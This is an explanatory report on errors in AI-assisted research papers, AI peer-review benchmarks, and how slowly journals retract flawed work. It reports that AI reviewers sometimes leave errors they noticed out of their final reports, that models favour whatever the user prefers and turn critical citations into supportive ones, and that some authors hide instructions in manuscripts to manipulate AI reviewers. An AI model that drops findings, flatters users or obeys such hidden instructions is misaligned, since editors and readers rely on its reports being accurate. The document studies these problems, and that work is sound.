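The headline could well be right for papers that people are now drafting with the strongest models. Neither Zhao and colleagues' audit nor Topaz's covers anything published after February 2026, so neither would show a more recent fall in fabricated references in journals. Repeating both audits on papers from 2027 would settle the question.

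### Errors that nobody can look up

Journals miss 85% of cases of an error that costs four cents to find, which might suggest that they miss even more of the harder errors. Zhao and colleagues argue something similar. They call science a best case because it has databases, citation rules and several layers of review, and they expect worse in court filings, clinical notes and policy reports.

Other errors inside a paper are harder to compare. Reviewers have a couple of hours and reasonably spend them on the methods and results. The average *BMJ* reviewer found about 30% of the serious planted errors, twice the share of fabricated references that disappeared between bioRxiv and the journals. The two studies were very different, but the gap is a reason not to assume that at least 85% of other errors also get through. Fabricated references get through mainly because nobody looks them up, whereas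 reviewers can't tell from the manuscript that a year of data is missing.

Misused references to real papers are closer to that second kind of error. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models filled in the sentences where existing papers cite earlier work. About 19% of the original human citations disputed the cited work or contrasted it with something else. The models made roughly half of the genuinely critical ones supportive. A study originally cited in order to disagree with it would then appear to support the citing paper.

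No database lookup would flag such a sentence, since the work exists and its details are correct. Finding the mistake requires reading both papers. Zhao and colleagues, like Hosseini, think such mistakes are a bigger problem than fabricated references because they are more common and harder to detect.

Problems of preference and judgement may disappear more slowly than failures of ability as models improve. Of the 50 findings that Queen and Zou retested, 22 had largely vanished, and most of those were failures of ability, such as miscounting letters or inventing citations. The 11 that persisted or grew stronger mostly concerned preferences and judgement. One of the three that grew stronger was the tendency to praise whatever the user favours.

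Editors who treat fabricated references as a sign of careless authors will see fewer of them as models improve and software corrects reference lists before submission. Papers with a misread source or a faulty merge will then reach editors with no errors in the reference list.

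## How many errors AI reviewers find, and how often they are wrong

An AI reviewer can read the parts of a paper that people skip, like the reference list, the appendix and the code. In tests of leading models from 2026, the best systems found 64% to 81% of the errors researchers had planted. They also made many criticisms that matched no planted error, and only an expert can tell which of those are right.

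### How the AAAI-26 system worked

Simply asking a general-purpose model to review a paper does not produce a good review. Biswas and colleagues therefore divided the job into steps when they built the system for AAAI-26:

1. Software converted the PDF into text, and the model received both versions.
2. The model examined the paper in five stages, each of which used the results of the earlier ones. The stages covered how the paper frames its problem, how clearly it is written, whether the experiments are adequate, whether the mathematics and algorithms are correct, and how much the paper adds to earlier research.
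3. In the stages on experiments and correctness, the model could run Python code to test a formula or a snippet of code. In the stage on earlier research, it could search the web for published work.
4. The model combined its findings into a draft. It then criticised the draft, looking for unsupported claims, missing details and statements that contradicted the paper, and revised it.
5. An automated check looked for problems such as a review that revealed the authors' names, and people inspected what it reported.

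To measure the benefit of these steps, Biswas and colleagues built a test called SPECS, in which a model planted 783 errors in copies of papers from the previous year's conference, one per copy. A model given a single prompt found 43% of the errors, and the full system found 64%. Detection improved most for errors in how a paper framed its problem, from 35% to 67%. Errors about a paper's significance were the hardest to find. The dedicated stage found 53% of them, but only 45% appeared in the final review, so an AI reviewer can notice an error and still leave it out of its report.

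### What authors and reviewers thought

The AAAI-26 organisers received 5,834 survey responses, 2,009 of them about AI reviews and the rest about human ones. Respondents rated AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest gap for identifying technical errors (0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2). They also thought AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues (a gap of 0.38) and to contain technical errors of their own (0.22). Authors supplied about two-thirds of the responses on human reviews but under a third of those on AI reviews, so the comparison partly reflects differences in who responded.

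Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI had raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. The AI review changed 14% of members' evaluations of the paper, by their own account, while 56% said it had not changed theirs. This effect is small given how highly the reviews were rated on technical errors. Many of the errors may have been too minor to affect a decision, or committee members may have overlooked the important ones. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI judged novelty and importance poorly. Others mentioned nitpicking, excessive length, and misread equations and tables.

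Some authors hide instructions in their manuscripts to manipulate AI reviewers. New guidelines in South Korea ban this practice, according to Retraction Watch.

### One hundred errors in psychology papers

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) measured how many errors AI reviewers miss, which a survey cannot do, by planting ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. It tested nine model configurations and two commercial services. GPT-5.5 did best, finding 71 of the 100 errors for about 30 cents a paper. Of the commercial services, Refine.ink, which costs about $50 a paper, found 57, and Reviewer3 found 30. Together, the systems found 93.

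The seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the details of preregistration (a public plan filed before a study begins) and the statement that the authors had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these, a reader cannot rule out that the authors tried many analyses and kept the one that worked, but no system flagged the omissions. Research agents make the same kind of omission when they run several experiments and report only the best. A list of statements that every paper should contain might help a model, as it helped the newcomers who used COBPeer, but Litvak does not report trying one.

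GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper, and roughly seven per paper matched planted errors. Some of the other comments may identify real flaws in the original papers, and some are probably false alarms. Litvak did not check them, so the test shows what share of the planted errors a system found but not what share of its comments were correct. Systems that found more errors generally made more comments, though there were exceptions. For example, GPT-5.5 with its reasoning mode switched off made 704 comments but found only 66 errors.

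Litvak worked with Claude to create the errors and spot-checked them instead of verifying all 100 by hand, so a few may not be errors. But a larger test in other fields gave a similar result. For *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), Nguyen, Hao and colleagues planted errors in papers in eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. Their best system found 71.6% of the errors.

### How much the model and its instructions matter

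Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints. The errors were in citations, numbers or mathematics, or were general problems such as a contradiction between the methods and the results. Each type came in subtle, clear and blatant versions. A subtle numerical error might change the second decimal place of a figure in the abstract, while a blatant one might make percentages add up to more than 100.

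Given a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. With nearly 6,000 words of instructions, Claude found 53.3% and Gemini 37.3%, but GPT-5.5 barely improved. On the machine-learning papers, the longer instructions helped all three, and GPT-5.5 found 81.1% of the errors, the highest share in the study. The strongest systems found between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors.

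How a system reads a paper also affects how many errors it finds. Nguyen and colleagues' best result came from OpenAIReview, a program that reads a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary of its definitions, equations and claims. With GPT-5.5, it found 71.6% of the errors, compared with 59.8% when the same model reviewed the whole paper in one pass. The summary seems to help most with errors that can be found only by comparing distant parts of a paper. OpenAIReview found 68.4% of errors in reasoning, compared with 36.8% for a single pass.

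Weaker models do far worse. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, on 145 planted errors. The models found 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary prompt and 22.2% when told to cross-check the paper's claims. When they received only the text, half of their reviews still described the missing figures. Specialised training has helped small models only modestly. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) trained a small model to keep a log of claims it still had to check, and it found 27% of planted logical errors, compared with 21% for the best alternative. Two other small models that Zubeldia and colleagues tested, both trained for reviewing, found less than 3%.

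An editor therefore learns little from knowing that a paper has had an AI review, unless they also know which model wrote the review and how. The date of the review also matters. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted 713 errors in machine-learning papers, each undermining one of a paper's main claims. The best model, GPT-5, found 39.1% of them when it could name up to ten suspicious passages. Some of the difference from the 2026 results comes from the study's design, because Xi and colleagues kept only errors missed by the model that wrote them.

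Gusev and Bernal Neira warn that a limitation measured on one model is evidence only about that model on that date. The newest models in these tests are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and developers have released stronger ones since, so today's best AI reviewers probably find more errors. None of these rates is comparable with the 30% from the *BMJ* trial, because the papers and the errors were different.

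Xi and colleagues describe SPOT (Son and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that uses 91 real errors from 83 papers instead of planted ones, but a person had to identify each error. The papers may also contain errors that nobody has recorded, which makes false alarms hard to count.

### Retrieving papers and running code

Zubeldia and colleagues built a reviewer of their own, Skepthical, that checks some claims with tools. It downloads cited papers and compares them with what the manuscript says about them. It also tests equations with algebra software and numerical claims with Python. They compared it with Claude Opus 4.7 in a single call, and with the same model in Claude Code, an agent that could run code and download papers but decided for itself whether to do so. All three followed essentially the same instructions. On the astrophysics papers, they detected these shares of the planted errors:

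| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, single call | 21% | 79% | 55% | 58% |
| Claude Code | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% |
| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% |

Running code helped with numbers and mathematics, where a short calculation can settle whether a claim is right. A script can check a total by adding up the entries, while a model that only reads the paper may accept a total that looks plausible. But Claude Code needed detailed instructions to be thorough. It wrote 21 substantial scripts while reviewing the astrophysics papers with those instructions, and none with only the one-sentence request. Its overall detection rate was 61% with the detailed instructions and 29% with the one-sentence request.

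Skepthical always downloaded the cited papers, while Claude Code never did, although it could have. This probably explains most of Skepthical's advantage on citations, because a model cannot detect from the manuscript alone that an obscure paper reported a different value or attached a condition to its result. Even so, Skepthical missed more than half of the citation errors, mainly because it had not selected the relevant claims to check.

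Downloading papers made no measurable difference to how many citation errors the three models found in machine learning. Working from memory, they found 47% of the errors there, compared with 17% in astrophysics. More of the machine-learning errors were ones that anybody familiar with the field could spot, such as crediting a well-known method to the wrong paper. The models' memory of that literature also seems to be better. Retrieval should therefore be most useful in smaller fields, where a model has less memorized literature to draw on.

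Skepthical uses models from three companies, so some of its lead in the table may come from combining them. GPT-5.5 with a 471-word list of what to look for did almost as well overall in astrophysics, finding 68.9% of the errors compared with Skepthical's 70.6%. These checks test only the numbers printed in the paper, so they would not expose the dropped year.

### False alarms on unaltered papers

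Zubeldia and colleagues also ran every reviewer on the original preprints and had other models and programs judge the criticisms. For every system except the two small models, fewer than 9% of the criticisms in astrophysics were clearly false. In machine learning, the figure ranged from 3.5% to 22.7%. They call this a false-positive rate, but it is a share of criticisms, not papers. With the one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 made 131 criticisms of the 15 machine-learning papers, and 12 were clearly false, which is 9.2% of the criticisms and an average of 0.8 per paper.

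Measuring false alarms as a share of all criticisms can make a reviewer look worse even when it raises fewer of them. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 raised fewer false alarms, but it also made fewer criticisms overall, so its rate rose to 13% (nine clearly false criticisms out of 69).

Criticisms of the mathematics were the least reliable. In machine learning, 67% of them were clearly false, compared with 3% of general criticisms. Instructions that raise the detection rate can also increase the share of false criticisms. In astrophysics, GPT-5.5 found more errors with the 471-word list than with the long instructions, but 17% of its criticisms were clearly false with the list, compared with 3% with the long instructions.

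Skepthical had low rates of false criticisms in both fields, 2.8% and 4.0%. However, its own mathematics software determined which mathematical criticisms were false, and no person checked the results. The test could therefore miss a false criticism if the software repeated the original mistake when checking it.

People who used OpenAIReview were less impressed than these rates might suggest. Nguyen and colleagues put it online and collected feedback on 1,360 reviews. About 41% of the votes on its comments were negative, and most complaints were about false alarms and trivial points. With GPT-5.5, OpenAIReview made about 16 comments per paper even on papers with many citations, awards or high review scores, compared with 22 on papers that had done badly.

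### Mistakes in 2,500 published papers

Another way to measure precision is to have people check the errors an AI reviewer reports in published papers. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) did this with 2,500 papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and the machine-learning journal *TMLR*. GPT-5 looked for objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula, a calculation error or a table that contradicts the text. It then made a second pass to remove suspected false alarms and mark the mistakes that might affect how a reader interprets the results.

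The checker reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers and an average of 4.66 per paper. The researchers examined 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. To measure the detection rate, they planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If both rates applied to the whole collection, the average paper would contain about 6.5 mistakes (4.66 × 0.832 ÷ 0.60).

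Most of the 263 confirmed mistakes are minor. The researchers considered 86 of them potentially substantive. The checker had marked 76 that way, including 62 of the researchers' 86. The sample probably makes the checker look better than it would on ordinary papers, because the researchers drew it from papers in which the checker had already reported a substantive mistake.

The number of reported mistakes per paper rose from 3.8 to 5.9 at NeurIPS between 2021 and 2025, and from 4.1 to 5.2 at ICLR between 2018 and 2025. ChatGPT was released during both periods, but Bianchi and colleagues did not measure which authors had used AI, and other things changed over the same years. Submissions to ICLR grew nearly twentyfold between 2018 and 2026, which left reviewers with less time. Authors may also have hurried more or included more mathematics, the most common place for mistakes.

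The error count still rose when Bianchi and colleagues checked only the first ten pages of NeurIPS papers. This makes longer appendices a less likely explanation for the increase, but it does not identify the cause. The researchers do not report the checker's precision by year, so it could also be raising more false alarms on recent papers. Comparing papers from the same conference and year whose authors had used AI to different degrees would give stronger evidence of whether AI use contributed.

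### Human and AI reviews of the same papers

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The human reviews were the journals' official ones, and three AI reviewers assessed the versions from before peer review. The AI reviewers could read supplementary files and any accompanying code, and could search the web except for the publisher's site. Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours judging whether each of 2,960 criticisms was correct and, if so, whether it was important and backed by enough evidence.

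| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, important and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79% | 36% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human, but a larger share of GPT-5.2's criticisms were worth acting on. The other two models did not differ significantly from the best human on the combined measure. The format may have helped the AI reviewers, because each could make at most five criticisms, while the human reviews averaged about nine. Kim and colleagues consider the limit a stricter test for the AI, but it also gives a reviewer good reason to leave out minor points such as typos.

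The judgments are also uncertain. When two scientists assessed the same criticism, they agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct. But most criticisms were correct, so they would often have agreed by chance, and their agreement was only fair after correcting for this. The six-point gap in correctness between GPT-5.2 and the best human is therefore less certain than the gap between the best and worst humans.

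Experts most often complained that the AI reviewers lacked knowledge of what is normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for not publishing enough detail to reproduce its analysis. The expert replied that such material stays inside CERN and nobody expects authors to release it. In 37 comments, experts pointed out that an AI reviewer had called something missing when the paper contained it. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that an air-pollution study had failed to correct a known bias in climate models, although the manuscript described the correction and gave the equation. Kim and colleagues suggest that the models lose track of details when they have to read many files.

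The models did best on work that human reviewers rarely have time for. GPT-5.2 compared the equations in a quantum-physics paper with its code and found that the paper did not make clear which of two methods it had used. An expert was impressed and admitted that they don't regularly check code because it takes too long. About 26% of the AI criticisms were ones no human reviewer had raised, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct.

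These papers all later appeared in selective journals, so the study is better evidence of the quality of criticism than of the ability to find a fatal error. Kim and colleagues later tested newer models with an automated judge. GPT-5.4 recovered 27% of the human reviewers' best criticisms when limited to five of its own, and 42% when limited to 15. Its precision stayed at about 95%, so at least for that model, the limit of five had excluded useful criticisms.

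### When serious errors are rare

Precision depends on the papers as well as on the reviewer. Suppose an AI reviewer issues a warning when it thinks a paper has a serious error. Let p be the share of papers that have one, d the detection rate, and f the share of sound papers that receive a false warning. Then:

precision = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

If the reviewer detects 60% of the serious errors and wrongly warns about 10% of sound papers, 1,000 papers would produce these results:

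| Papers with a serious error | Correct warnings | False warnings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 180 | 70 | 72% |
| 100 | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| 20 | 12 | 98 | 11% |

The reviewer is equally good at telling flawed papers from sound ones in every row. But when only 2% of the papers have a serious error, eight of every nine warnings are false, because there are far more sound papers to flag by mistake. A conference that tested the system on badly flawed papers and then used it on careful ones would see a higher share of false warnings than it expected. It might then start ignoring warnings, including the 12 correct ones.

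An editor could choose to act only on warnings that two AI reviewers both give. If the reviewers erred independently, they would both flag about seven of the 20 serious errors and about ten sound papers. Precision would rise from 11% to 42%, but the detection rate would fall from 60% to 36%. If the reviewers tended to raise the same false alarms, precision would rise less.

### Models that miss the same errors

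A second AI reviewer can also catch errors that the first one missed, provided that the two have different blind spots. Suppose each of them misses a share m of the errors, and r is the correlation between them, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always miss the same errors. Then:

share that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors independently, both would miss 9% of errors. Zubeldia and colleagues compared six reviewing set-ups on the astrophysics errors and found correlations between pairs of set-ups from about 0.2 to 0.54. With correlations in that range, both reviewers would miss between 13% and 20% of errors.

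Systems that work differently can complement each other well. For numerical errors, the correlation between what Skepthical caught and what Claude Code caught was only about 0.04. One ran a fixed set of checks, while the other wrote its own scripts. Separately, they found 80% and 91% of these errors, so together they would be expected to find about 98%.

In the other tests, the models missed the same errors much more often. If the 11 systems in Litvak's test had missed errors independently and all the errors had been equally hard to find, each error would have had about a one in 6,500 chance of being missed by all of them. In fact, all 11 systems missed seven of the 100 errors. Nguyen and colleagues' six models together found 83.3% of the errors, whereas independent reviewers with the same individual detection rates would have found 99%.

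Combining different models is still worthwhile. In Litvak's test, it found 22 more errors than the best single result, while running the same model three times found nothing new. But combining models also produces more false alarms. Litvak's 11 systems made 3,641 comments on ten papers, counting duplicates, and somebody would have to check them.

Kim and colleagues compared every criticism from one reviewer with every criticism from another, and found that 21% of the pairs matched when both reviewers were AIs but only about 3% when both were human. Part of this gap arises because the AI reviews contained fewer criticisms. Two identical lists of four criticisms would match in 25% of pairs, and two of nine in only 11%. Still, the AI reviewers clearly repeated each other. On average, one of them raised 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms and all three together raised 46%, but they would have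 raised about 61% if they had been independent.

Replacing one human reviewer with an AI would have reduced the variety of criticisms only slightly, because an AI repeated about as many of a human reviewer's criticisms as a second human did (26%). Replacing the whole panel would have changed many of the criticisms, because the three AI reviewers commented on 83% of the parts of a paper that the humans commented on, but often made different points about them.

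A reviewing model might also overlook errors that a similar model wrote. For FLAWS, Xi and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write the errors and discard any that seemed too easy. They then told a fresh copy of each model that the paper contained an error and asked the copy to find it. GPT-5 missed 47% of its own errors, and Gemini missed 53%. The researchers didn't run this part of the test on any other model, so the errors may just have been hard to find.

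Zubeldia and colleagues' results allow a rough test of whether models are worse at finding errors written by their own family, because a Claude model wrote the astrophysics errors and a Gemini model wrote the machine-learning ones. If so, Claude should have done relatively well in machine learning and Gemini relatively badly. The results with the one-sentence prompt fit this pattern. Claude's detection rate was seven points higher in machine learning than in astrophysics, GPT-5.5's was three points higher and Gemini's was one point lower. With the long instructions, Claude's improvement from astrophysics to machine learning was no larger than GPT-5.5's. The differences are too small to support a conclusion either way.

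Errors that a model plants may also be easier for a similar model to find than errors it makes by accident. A model plants an error by changing a correct text, but an accidental error may come from a gap in its training that a similar model could share. Such a shared gap may be one reason the AI auditor in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* did not consistently notice when AI agents had misread the direction of an effect.

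## How long published errors last before retraction or correction

Errors that get past both human and AI reviewers can stay in print for years. Journals typically retract a paper one and a half to two and a half years after publishing it, and some retractions take much longer. No reliable figure exists yet for papers written with AI.

### From a complaint to a notice

Besides correcting or retracting a paper, a journal can publish an expression of concern, a warning that the paper is in doubt. A complaint usually goes through these steps:

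1. A reader writes to the journal about a problem, or posts it on a site such as PubPeer, where the editors may or may not see it.
2. An editor decides whether the concern is credible and, if it is, opens an inquiry.
3. The editor asks the authors for an explanation and often for their data.
4. If the problem might be misconduct, the authors' university or hospital investigates who was responsible and whether they acted deliberately.
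5. The editor decides what to do, and the publisher issues any notice.

Nobody knows how long it takes on average to notice a published error, or to act on it once it is reported, because journals seldom disclose when they first heard of a problem. *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误* (文, 2026) attributes this finding to a November 2026 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which recommends that journals publish that date. Without it, a retraction after two years could mean that nobody noticed the error for 23 months, or that a reader complained in the first week and the journal took the rest of the time to act.

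In one slow case, which had nothing to do with AI, *Scientific Reports* published a claim in September 2021 that an exploding asteroid had destroyed an ancient city near the Dead Sea. According to בליזובסקי (2026), in *האקדמיות בארה"ב*, the journal published a paper in 2022 pointing out errors in the data analysis, but did not retract the original until April 2025. The retraction came 43 months after the original paper and at least 27 months after the criticism.

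The Academies' committee wants journals to assess a complaint within four weeks, according to LaLIST's *Les articles de recherche erronés devraient être rétractés plus rapidement* (2026). It wants them to finish reviewing a single paper within 12 weeks in most cases, and within six months in nearly all. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose guidelines many publishers follow, asks for a prompt response but sets no deadline. The research ethicist C. K. Gunsalus told *Nature* that the timetable was sensible, but that some of the committee's other advice repeats familiar norms that are hard to enforce.

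Deadlines will not help much if journals lack the staff to meet them. STAT's *Why are journals so slow at corrections and retractions?* (2023) describes a culture of fear around corrections and editors overwhelmed by allegations. Authors cause delays too. *Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight* (2026), a review of 335 retracted papers, found some record of the authors' response for 96. It counted 43 cases in which the authors never replied and 34 in which they contested the retraction.

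An institutional investigation can delay a retraction or correction by years. Retraction Watch reported in November 2026 that misconduct cases in South Korea often remain unresolved for years. According to the National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions*, the committee therefore wants editors to judge a paper's reliability separately from any investigation into intent and blame. Journals should warn readers with an interim notice. Institutions can also share what they find. *Maintaining the integrity of the biomedical research record* notes that US rules revised in 2024 explicitly allow them to contact journals during a misconduct case, despite their duty of confidentiality.

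### How long retractions take

文 gives 2.4 years as the usual time from publication to retraction, based on the Retraction Watch database, while בליזובסקי puts it at about three years. The figure depends heavily on the publisher. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, analysed 46,087 retractions that the database had recorded by February 2026. These are the results for six of the ten publishers:

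| Publisher | Median time to retraction | Retractions per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE | 41 days | 17.7 |
| Hindawi | 480 days | 320.0 |
| Elsevier | 558 days | 4.0 |
| Springer Nature | 643 days | 9.1 |
| Wiley | 940 days | 6.2 |
| PLOS | 1,568 days | 26.8 |

Oppenlaender does not give a median for all ten publishers together, but the separate medians and counts imply it is under 22 months. The 2.4-year figure is therefore probably a mean, which a few very late retractions can raise considerably.

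The engineering society IEEE accounts for more than a fifth of these retractions, nearly all of them of conference papers. It retracted thousands of papers quickly, but 9,526 of its notices give little or no information about the cause, so readers cannot tell what kinds of error led to them.

Papers with honest errors tend to be retracted sooner than those involving misconduct. *Retractions in Rheumatology* found a median time to retraction of 13 months for data errors, 18 months for misconduct and 5 months for other reasons. Older studies cited in *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) found 23 to 24 months for unintentional mistakes and 28 to 40 months for misconduct. This is probably because authors who made an honest mistake can report it themselves, while those who invented data have a strong incentive to resist retraction.

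Time to retraction varies much more within each reason for retraction than between reasons. A quarter of the rheumatology papers with data errors took at least 47 months to retract. Across all reasons, 31% of the rheumatology papers took more than three years and 18% took more than five.

Medians in other samples are similar. *Integrity in Radiation Oncology Research* reports 1.6 years for 108 retracted studies, and *Retraction and correction of scientific articles due to conflicts of interest* reports 2.6 years (948 days) for 748 papers. A conflict of interest was the only stated reason for 32 of the 748, so the second median mostly reflects papers that had other problems too.

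These figures cover only retractions. Retraction Watch's database contains 790 corrections from Oppenlaender's ten publishers, surely a small fraction of the corrections those publishers have issued, so it cannot show how long an ordinary correction takes.

### The 550-day figure for "AI-related" papers

*The Long Tail of AI Errors* (D'souza, 2026), a post on the blog of Enago, a company that sells a citation checker, gives a median of 550 days before retraction for 764 papers flagged for AI-related issues, but names no source. The median almost certainly comes from *Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight*, a review that reports the same figure for its 335 papers. The 764 may be a garbled version of the 765 records that the review excluded.

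The review covers 335 papers whose main subject was AI, machine learning or a related technique, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote them. The oldest dates from 2012, a decade before ChatGPT. Only two of the retraction notices mention that the authors admitted using AI to prepare the paper.

Most of the papers appeared in special issues, and the most common reason for retraction was compromised peer review, which can mean that someone faked or manipulated the reviews. The 550-day figure therefore mainly reflects how long publishers took to remove dubious papers on a fashionable subject, and does not show how long a model's mistakes stay in print.

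A comparable figure for papers written with AI would be hard to calculate, because few notices identify a model as the cause. One exception, reported by Retraction Watch, is a case study that the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted over AI-manipulated images. In other cases the cause is disputed. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* page also reports that Sweden's national misconduct committee dismissed a case about allegedly hallucinated references in a book, whose author attributed them to ordinary editing mistakes.

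### Why recent papers seem to have short lags

Even a study with a perfect list of AI-assisted papers would probably underestimate the lag, because it could include only papers that journals had already retracted. Suppose that 100 of the papers published each year will eventually be retracted, 20 in each of the five years after publication. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that all of them come out on 1 January. At the end of 2026, the retractions would look like this:

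| Year of publication | Retracted so far | Still to come | Median lag so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 100 | 0 | 2.5 years |
| 2024 | 60 | 40 | 1.5 years |
| 2026 | 20 | 80 | 0.5 years |

Journals retract papers no faster than before. They seem five times as fast only because the slow retractions of the newer papers have not happened yet.

Grouping papers by the year of retraction has a similar problem if the number of flawed papers is growing. Suppose it doubles every year, from 100 published in 2022 to 1,600 published in 2026, and journals take as long as before to retract them. They would retract 620 papers during 2026, 320 of them less than a year old. The median lag would be just under one year, compared with two and a half years if the number of flawed papers had stayed the same.

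AI-assisted papers are recent and increasingly common, so both problems apply. A paper written with ChatGPT can be at most four years old, so no study can yet include one that took five years to retract. A fairer method gives every paper the same amount of time, for instance by comparing the share of each year's papers that journals retracted within 12 months of publication. In the first example, that share would be the same every year.

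### Retractions depend on who is looking

A paper is retracted only if someone finds the problem and the publisher is willing to act, so a publisher's retraction rate doesn't directly measure how often its papers are wrong. Hindawi's rate is 80 times Elsevier's, but many of its retractions came in bulk in 2022 and 2023, after Wiley had bought the company and investigated papers from paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated manuscripts.

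The computing society ACM has a catalogue that goes back to 1997, but its first recorded retraction dates from 2020, and 348 of its 354 retractions relate to a single incident. ACM has published more than 600,000 papers, and some of those from before 2020 probably contained unreliable results. It describes its threshold for retraction as "extremely high". It also keeps works it has removed from its website in a private archive, so outsiders cannot count them.

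Differences between countries and fields are just as hard to interpret. Baas (2025) suggests in *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions* that they partly reflect how closely people examine the work and how easy it is to retract.

Enforcement also affects the lag. PLOS has the longest median lag of the ten publishers but retracts papers at nearly seven times Elsevier's rate. It may be slow, or it may be more willing than other publishers to reopen old cases. A publisher could shorten its median lag by ignoring complaints about old papers. Likewise, if retractions for fabricated references rise sharply in 2027, the reason may be that publishers have started checking reference lists.

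### Who raises the alarm

Records usually show who initiated a retraction, not necessarily who found the error. Of the 335 retractions in *Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight*, editors or outside audits initiated 329 and authors five, with one joint case. This is only weak evidence that authors rarely report their own mistakes, because people who have manipulated peer review are unlikely to report themselves. The five author-initiated retractions took a median of 365 days, but the difference from the others was not statistically significant.

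Retraction Watch's labels are weak evidence of how often an ordinary reader's complaint leads to a retraction. Oppenlaender found that 36% of the retractions had a "third party" label, but about 72% of these came from Hindawi and IOS Press, whose records are mostly mass retractions.

The person who notices an error often has unusual knowledge. Cabanac recognised a false citation of his own work in a dentistry journal. Retraction Watch's *Journal’s investigation into paper finds modern text in images* (2026) describes how a specialist in typefaces helped get a 2019 economics paper about a work programme in post-war Italy retracted. Images supposedly produced in the mid-20th century contained modern type, which few economists would have noticed. The paper, which nobody has linked to AI, was retracted about seven years after publication.

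### From publication to notice in AI-assisted papers

Few AI-assisted papers have a well-documented correction history, and most of those that do were corrected or withdrawn fairly quickly. OpenAI withdrew three mathematics preprints within a day of posting them. The dentistry journal took about two months, from January to March 2026, to correct a citation that a language model had suggested and Cabanac had reported. That correction was unusually simple because nobody had to redo an analysis.

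The editorial with fake references in the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* took longer to retract, about six months from publication, although AI use there is only suspected. That is still quick compared with the asteroid and Italian work programme cases. AI-assisted papers with faulty code or data may take just as long to correct or retract, but they are too recent for anyone to know.

The National Academies planned to release a report on corrections on 19 November 2026, but they paused the release and had to correct the report after *Science* found references that looked fabricated. According to the National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026), the cited works were real, but some of the authors' first names were wrong. Staff had added references while revising the report after peer review, and nobody had checked the new ones, although the Academies' policy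 requires a final check.

The corrected report came out on 24 November, five days late. The Academies could move quickly because they controlled the text and didn't have to wait for outside authors or a university. They also ran the report through an AI detector, which flagged nothing. AI could still have introduced the wrong names, because a program can garble a reference in a passage a person wrote.

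### Citations before and after retraction

Thornhill (2026), in *Retracted, but still cited*, matched the Retraction Watch database with an open citation index and found 979,533 citations to 46,425 retracted papers. Of the citations with a usable date, 33% came after the retraction. The rest came before there was a retraction notice for readers to find, so retracting papers faster might limit the spread of errors more than labeling retracted papers better.

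Some citations after a retraction are unavoidable, because the citing paper may already have been finished. But only a tenth came within 76 days of the retraction, and the median gap was 614 days, long enough for most authors to have found out. The citations are spread widely, with a median of three per retracted paper, so focusing on a few notorious papers would miss most of them. Thornhill's count combines citations that rely on a retracted paper with those that criticise it.

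People often keep citing a paper despite labels on it. In the radiation oncology sample, 101 of the 108 retracted studies had a watermark and PubMed recorded 104 of the retractions, yet the median paper received one citation before retraction and one afterwards. Retraction Watch reports a new study in which warnings on published papers did not change citation rates.

Papers that took longer to retract tend to have more citations, with a correlation of 0.4 in *Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight*. Much of this is probably because papers retracted later had more time to collect citations. When the researchers measured each paper's citations against those of similar publications in its field, the correlation fell to 0.13.

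### Evidence reviews and AI search tools

Citing a flawed paper in a systematic review can do more damage than most citations, because reviewers combine the numbers from several studies. Suppose a review averages five trials of equal size. Four find that a drug has no effect, and the fifth, because of a coding error, finds that it cuts deaths by 10 percentage points. The review will report a benefit of two points. If the journal later retracts the fifth trial, the notice appears on that trial, but the review still reports two points until someone recalculates the average. A clinical guideline based on the review would then need to be revised too.

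*Maintaining the integrity of the biomedical research record* warns that delays can expose patients to unnecessary and sometimes dangerous treatment. Oppenlaender cites research that found retracted work in public policy documents. Nobody seems to have counted how many reviews or guidelines rely on AI-assisted papers with errors, and counting them would be hard while so few notices mention AI.

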